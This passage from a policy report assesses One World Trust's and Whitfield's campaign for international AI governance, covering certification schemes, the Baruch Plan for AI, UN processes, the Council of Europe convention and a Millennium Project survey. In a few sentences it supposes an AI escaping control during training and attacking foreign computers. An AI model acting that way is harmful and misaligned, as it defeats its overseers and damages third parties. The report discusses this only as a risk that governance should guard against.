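2. The ban extends to other goods whose supply chains involve the model. A carmaker that designs its cars with it loses export markets too, which gives local businesses a reason to press their government to join.
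3. Certified states stop exporting advanced chips to the country, so the company struggles to train a successor.
4. The government either adopts the standards and applies for a certificate or accepts the losses.

The fourth step depends on how much of the market the certified states control. Say the company could earn 100 worldwide, and meeting the standards would cost it 20. If 70 of those earnings come from certified states, the company earns 30 if its country stays out of the scheme and 80 if it joins, so it wants its government to join. If only 10 come from certified states, it earns 90 if its country stays out and still 80 if it joins, so the trade ban fails. The scheme could put heavy pressure on a small exporting country, but much less on the United States or China, which have huge markets at home. If the United States stayed out, its trading partners would also have to ban a wide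 range of American goods, and many would probably find that too costly.

Trade restrictions also do little about harm that doesn't involve trade. The company could publish its model for anyone to download, and customs officers could not stop the copies. The country's army could use the model, since the scheme covers only civilian AI. An AI that escaped control during training could attack computers abroad before the company had anything to sell. The only measure in the scheme that could prevent this last case is cutting off chips, which works only if the country has no stockpile or chip factories of its own.

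Jurisdictional certification is therefore a good way to spread standards among countries that want to trade, but it is poorly suited to stopping a determined great power, and Whitfield needs the great powers to agree if he wants to do that.

How the rules would apply inside each state remains an open question for One World Trust, which commissioned a paper on whether the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's plan for national regulation could work internationally. Scherer would have an agency certify AI systems as safe and make developers of uncertified systems fully liable for the harm those systems cause. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it cannot compensate anyone after human extinction.

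### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan was the best-known attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN on 14 June 1946 on behalf of the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, the plan called for international control of all dangerous nuclear research, arsenals, facilities and supply chains. A new UN authority would carry out inspections, and no state could veto the punishment of violators.

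The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before it accepted controls. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. It was building its own bomb, and had reason to fear an authority in which America's allies held most of the votes. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

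An AI treaty would face a similar problem. The leading country would have to slow down before it could be sure its rivals had done the same, and the others would have to accept inspections while they were still behind.

Whitfield has a small part in a campaign to revive the idea. *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal by the coalition's founder, Guerreschi, names the World Federalist Movement as a founding partner. It credits Whitfield with 60 hours of work and $600, and Guerreschi with 750 hours. The coalition wants an AI safety agency, an agency for secure computing and a public laboratory with a budget of several hundred billion dollars. The appeal raised nothing on the site where it was posted, and it lists lack of support from the superpowers first among the likely causes of failure.

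Guerreschi (2025), in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, blames ordinary treaty-making for past failures. He proposes an assembly like the one that drafted the US constitution in 1787, with extra weight for China, the United States and other powerful states. Such an assembly could produce a text faster, but it would not settle who has to disarm first or whether the great powers keep a veto.

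At that stage Guerreschi said the world could not rely on China and the United States to define the treaty. In a later appeal, he says everything is in the hands of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and describes a campaign to persuade Trump through people around him. The change is realistic about power, but a treaty negotiated by two leaders alone would lack the inclusiveness that makes Whitfield prefer the UN. The Trust hasn't committed to either version. It lists a Baruch Plan for AI among several proposals whose supporters should work together.

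### A world federal government

The framework convention doesn't require a world government, which remains the federalists' long-term aim. In its reply to Suleyman and Bremmer, the Trust calls a world federal government "a distant prospect" but wants to explore it further, especially in case of a global crisis.

Such a government would solve the problem of states staying outside the convention, because it would govern every state. Its universal reach would also make it dangerous. People can flee a national tyranny, and other countries can oppose it, but a world tyranny would have no rivals and might use advanced AI to stay in power indefinitely. Guerreschi acknowledges that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than risk a treaty that leads to an authoritarian dystopia.

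World federalists reply that they would divide the power of world institutions and limit it through subsidiarity. That principle would keep a world government from controlling schools and most taxes. It would offer less protection in the case of AI, because control of the most advanced AI is one of the powers federalists would give to global institutions, and it could be the greatest of them.

Dividing that power looks more promising. Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate a political council from a scientific commission, a standards agency, a laboratory and a body that settles disputes. Democracy Without Borders would add parliamentary oversight. Inspectors who cannot build AI are much less threatening than an organisation that inspects everyone else's systems and owns the most powerful one. On this point Whitfield's convention is safer than the coalition's plan or the Canadian one, because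 it doesn't depend on a joint laboratory.

The Trust's riskiest idea is turning to world government in a crisis. Frightened governments tend to hand over emergency powers quickly and think about limits later. If federalists want this option, they should work out the limits well before anyone needs it.

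## What did he ask of the UN and other bodies, and what came of it?

One World Trust and the working group put proposals to the UN at most stages of its recent negotiations on AI. The Trust gives dates for its contributions to the Global Digital Compact and to the High-level Advisory Body, the UN Secretary-General's expert group on AI. It made some in its own name and others through the working group, but doesn't say which. Whitfield chairs both, so the difference is small in practice.

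| Date | UN process | Who made the submission |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Global Digital Compact | The Trust or the working group |
| Autumn 2023 | High-level Advisory Body | The Trust or the working group |
| Around the start of 2024 | Pact for the Future, for the first ("zero") draft | The working group |
| February 2024 | High-level Advisory Body and Global Digital Compact | The Trust or the working group |
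| March and August 2024 | Global Digital Compact | The Trust or the working group |
| Around early 2025 | Design of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | The working group, including the Trust |
| 2025 | Review of the World Summit on the Information Society | The working group |

They also argued their case in public. One World Trust's *AI Regulation and the UNs Global Digital Compact* lists Whitfield as a speaker on a panel with the directors of digital policy organisations in Cape Town, Hong Kong, Buenos Aires and Berlin. The panellists came from a wider range of places than the working group's members.

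Lars Lünenburger, a member of the working group, sent the last submission, which the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) has published. He argued that the summit's programme cannot provide overarching governance because it deals with one sector at a time, while AI affects all of them. He asked the UN to make AI safety an explicit topic and to mention AGI and superintelligence by name. This request was modest compared with the group's earlier aim of having treaty negotiators appointed by about that time.

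### The proposal for the Pact

The working group made its most specific request in its submission on the Pact for the Future. The World Federalist Movement sent the UN a plan with four steps:

1. Governments treat a global framework for AI governance as urgent.
2. The Pact sets out how to establish it, building on the Advisory Body's interim report and on the final report due by 31 August 2024.
3. The Pact convenes a world conference on AI governance as soon as possible in 2025, open to companies and civil society as well as states.
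4. States then appoint negotiators for a UN framework convention on AI.

In the earlier roadmap published by Democracy Without Borders, the world conference was to meet in 2023. The planned date had since moved to 2025, but Whitfield's deadline for a working regime was still mid-2028.

The working group's precedents, the climate and law of the sea conventions, both took years to enter into force. The climate convention took about three years. Negotiators first met in February 1991 and adopted the text in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. The law of the sea convention took almost 21 years. Its conference opened in December 1973 and adopted the text in April 1982, and it entered into force in November 1994.

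If the world conference had gone ahead in 2025 and negotiators had first met in January 2026, an AI treaty would enter into force in early 2029 if it took as long as the climate convention, and at the end of 2046 if it took as long as the law of the sea convention. Even the earlier date is after Whitfield's deadline.

Even the first of these estimates is optimistic. The Kyoto Protocol, which added binding emission targets, took effect in February 2005, 14 years after the first talks. If an AI convention also left its limits on dangerous systems to a later protocol, and governments moved no faster, those limits would take effect in about 2040.

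Most of the delay to the law of the sea convention came after the negotiators had finished. Industrial countries objected to its rules on deep seabed mining, and most of them stayed out until a 1994 agreement changed those rules. The countries best able to exploit the seabed's minerals were the least willing to share control of them. The United States and China might well be just as reluctant to share control of AI.

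### What the UN created

Leaders adopted the Pact, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex, at a UN summit in New York on 22–23 September 2024. The Pact did not convene a world conference or start treaty negotiations. According to *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), the UN billed the Compact as a comprehensive framework for governing digital technology and AI. In practice, its main results for AI governance were a scientific panel and an annual discussion.

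Both had been among the seven recommendations in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a network to build countries' expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of the seven was a treaty or a regulatory agency. The Advisory Body separately discussed an international AI agency as something governments might need to consider if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

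The Advisory Body saw the problem much as Whitfield did. It called the need for global governance "irrefutable", because companies use AI across borders and no state can control it alone. It also found that seven countries had joined all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 had joined none. Whitfield could cite those figures to support a process open to everyone. But the Advisory Body wanted governments to begin by sharing evidence and good practice, and to report serious AI incidents voluntarily.

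The OECD says these recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Compact. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* dates the final report to 19 September 2024, three days before the summit opened, so most of that inspiration must have come from the interim report of December 2023.

Governments then had to agree on how the two bodies would work. The United Nations (2025) invited interested organisations to an online consultation on 18 February 2025. CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* summarises an early outline, under which the Dialogue would produce only non-binding results. The General Assembly created both bodies in August 2025. The Trust, which had submitted recommendations with the working group, called the process "far too slow".

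The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. When it first met in early March 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the world urgently needed a shared, science-based understanding of AI, as The Manila Times' *The need for AI governance more urgent than ever* (2026) reports. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) says a comprehensive one will follow in 2027.

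The panel is the UN body closest to what the Trust wanted, though it can only warn governments and has no power to make them act. It produced its first report in four months, far less time than the climate panel needs for a full assessment. One of its two chairs is Yoshua Bengio. Whitfield had cited him in 2023 for shortening his forecast of when AGI would arrive. Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt.

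### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Dialogue meets for two days a year, does not negotiate, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027, about a year before Whitfield's deadline.

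The Dialogue resembles the forum Whitfield proposed as a first step, except that it has not been asked to prepare a convention. It is therefore open to the criticism Mueller made of the Internet Governance Forum.

Camelli and de Mooij want more from the Dialogue and propose that its first two sessions prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate and carry out. One annex would set up common tests for frontier models, and another would compare ways of coordinating the existing institutions. They argue that work on climate change and pandemics advanced only when governments brought scattered initiatives into one framework, which is very close to Whitfield's reasoning. To negotiate the roadmap, however, governments would have to meet elsewhere or change the Dialogue's mandate.

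The Trust's complaint about speed seems fair. Almost 22 months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Dialogue, while the climate negotiators went from their first session to a finished treaty in 15 months.

### Did the submissions have any influence?

The UN now has a scientific panel and a forum, both of which the Trust had called for. This is weak evidence that the Trust or the working group influenced the result, because the Advisory Body received written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and the climate panel, which it cites, was an obvious model. The opening announcement in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* mentions thousands of participants and some 1,600 written contributions by the time of the Geneva meeting.

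A distinctive proposal that reappeared in the final text would be better evidence, but governments left out the working group's most distinctive one, a world conference that would lead to appointing treaty negotiators.

### The United States, China and the middle powers

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun talks outside the UN. In September 2026, after a summit between the two countries, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with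 AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

An incident channel could be valuable because, if an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, the US government could use it to explain that the attack was an accident. The talks also support Whitfield's view that the two countries have enough in common to negotiate. They give less support to his preference for the UN, since Trump and Xi can reach an understanding without giving any other country a say.

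Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who were both involved in the UN Advisory Body, favour a different route. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, share information about frontier risks and help governments regulate. It would not license every model, and it need not start as a universal treaty body. Countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could set it up and let the United States and China join later, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

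This agency could start work much sooner than a UN convention, and its members could build expertise while the great powers argued. But most of the companies building the strongest models are based in the United States and China. Without those two countries as members, the agency would have no authority to inspect the companies there, so it could not prevent the disaster that Whitfield fears most. It would be more useful as preparation for a wider treaty than as a replacement for one.

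### The Council of Europe's convention

The working group got closer to the negotiations at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It has had observer status at the Council's Committee on AI since January 2023, although Whitfield's 2021 article had listed the Council's work among several initiatives that fell short of the comprehensive global governance he thought the world needed.

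Observers can contribute to the discussion but cannot vote, and the working group was one of many. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists others, including Human Rights Watch, the International Chamber of Commerce and the Partnership on AI. So it would be hard to trace any clause in the treaty to the working group.

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee drafted it in two years with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China, India and Russia did not take part. Governments can therefore write an AI treaty quickly, at least when those taking part already mostly agree.

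They also wrote a narrow one. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has the following limits:

- It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly or deal with the risks in some other way.
- It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network reported during the negotiations that civil society observers were pushing for a broad scope, without such exceptions.
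- It excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third limit matters most for Whitfield's argument. A company could lose control of an advanced AI while training or testing it, before the convention would normally apply. The convention is useful to citizens when a government algorithm wrongly denies them a benefit, but it was never meant to control superintelligence.

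The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. A signature alone does not bind a state, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, to enter into force. The Council of Europe (2026) reports almost a hundred activities to raise awareness of the convention and encourage governments to sign and ratify it. The Council has since replaced the old committee with one on new digital technologies in general, which held its first full meeting on 15–17 April 2026. Former observers had to go through a new admission procedure.

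### The Millennium Project's study

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has studied opinion on the kind of institutions Whitfield wants. He has no documented role in the study, which is relevant here only as evidence of other people's views.

The first phase gathered views on 22 questions from 55 AI experts and leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the heads of several AI companies. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) explains that some gave interviews and some wrote answers, while the researchers took the views of others from online statements, so being listed doesn't show that a person took part. The questions also leaned towards regulation, and one asked what enforcement powers would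 make a UN convention on AGI effective.

The second phase was a Real-Time Delphi, a survey in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) says that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes it as a survey of 335 people, which is much closer to the number who signed in than to the number who answered.

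Participants rated five models of global governance:

| Model | Rated its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by specialised AI systems | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised computing centres | 42% |
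| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for AGI and for other AI | 41% |

The UN agency did only slightly better than decentralised AGI, which is almost the opposite approach. Even in a random sample of 229 people, each percentage would have a margin of error of more than six points, so the order means little. The Millennium Project instead recruited participants through its own branches and contacts, and people chose whether to answer. Of those who gave their gender, 76 per cent were men.

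A UN treaty seems to have had more support, with 57 per cent of participants giving 9 or 10 out of 10 to the idea that a UN agency should require compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI. But they were rating only how the agency should be designed, on the assumption that there would be one. Their comments were more divided. One participant called the UN the only feasible place for collaborative governance, while another thought trade blocs and military alliances would have far more leverage over research. The second view fits the trade-based certification scheme that the Trust has considered.

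The third phase produced five scenarios for how AGI governance might develop by 2035. The Millennium Project (2026) published them that August in a report on all three phases, with its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, as lead author. The scenarios describe possible futures, so they are not evidence of how likely a UN agency is or how well one would work.

Glenn has also taken similar ideas to the UN. He chaired an expert panel that included Bengio and Russell for a council of former presidents of the General Assembly. In May 2025 the panel asked for four things, listed in the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025): a special General Assembly session on AGI, a global observatory, a system to certify safe AGI, and consideration of a UN convention and an international agency. The panel's members were far better known than Whitfield's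 working group and had a more direct route to the General Assembly, but the resolution the Assembly passed three months later provided only for the scientific panel and the Dialogue.
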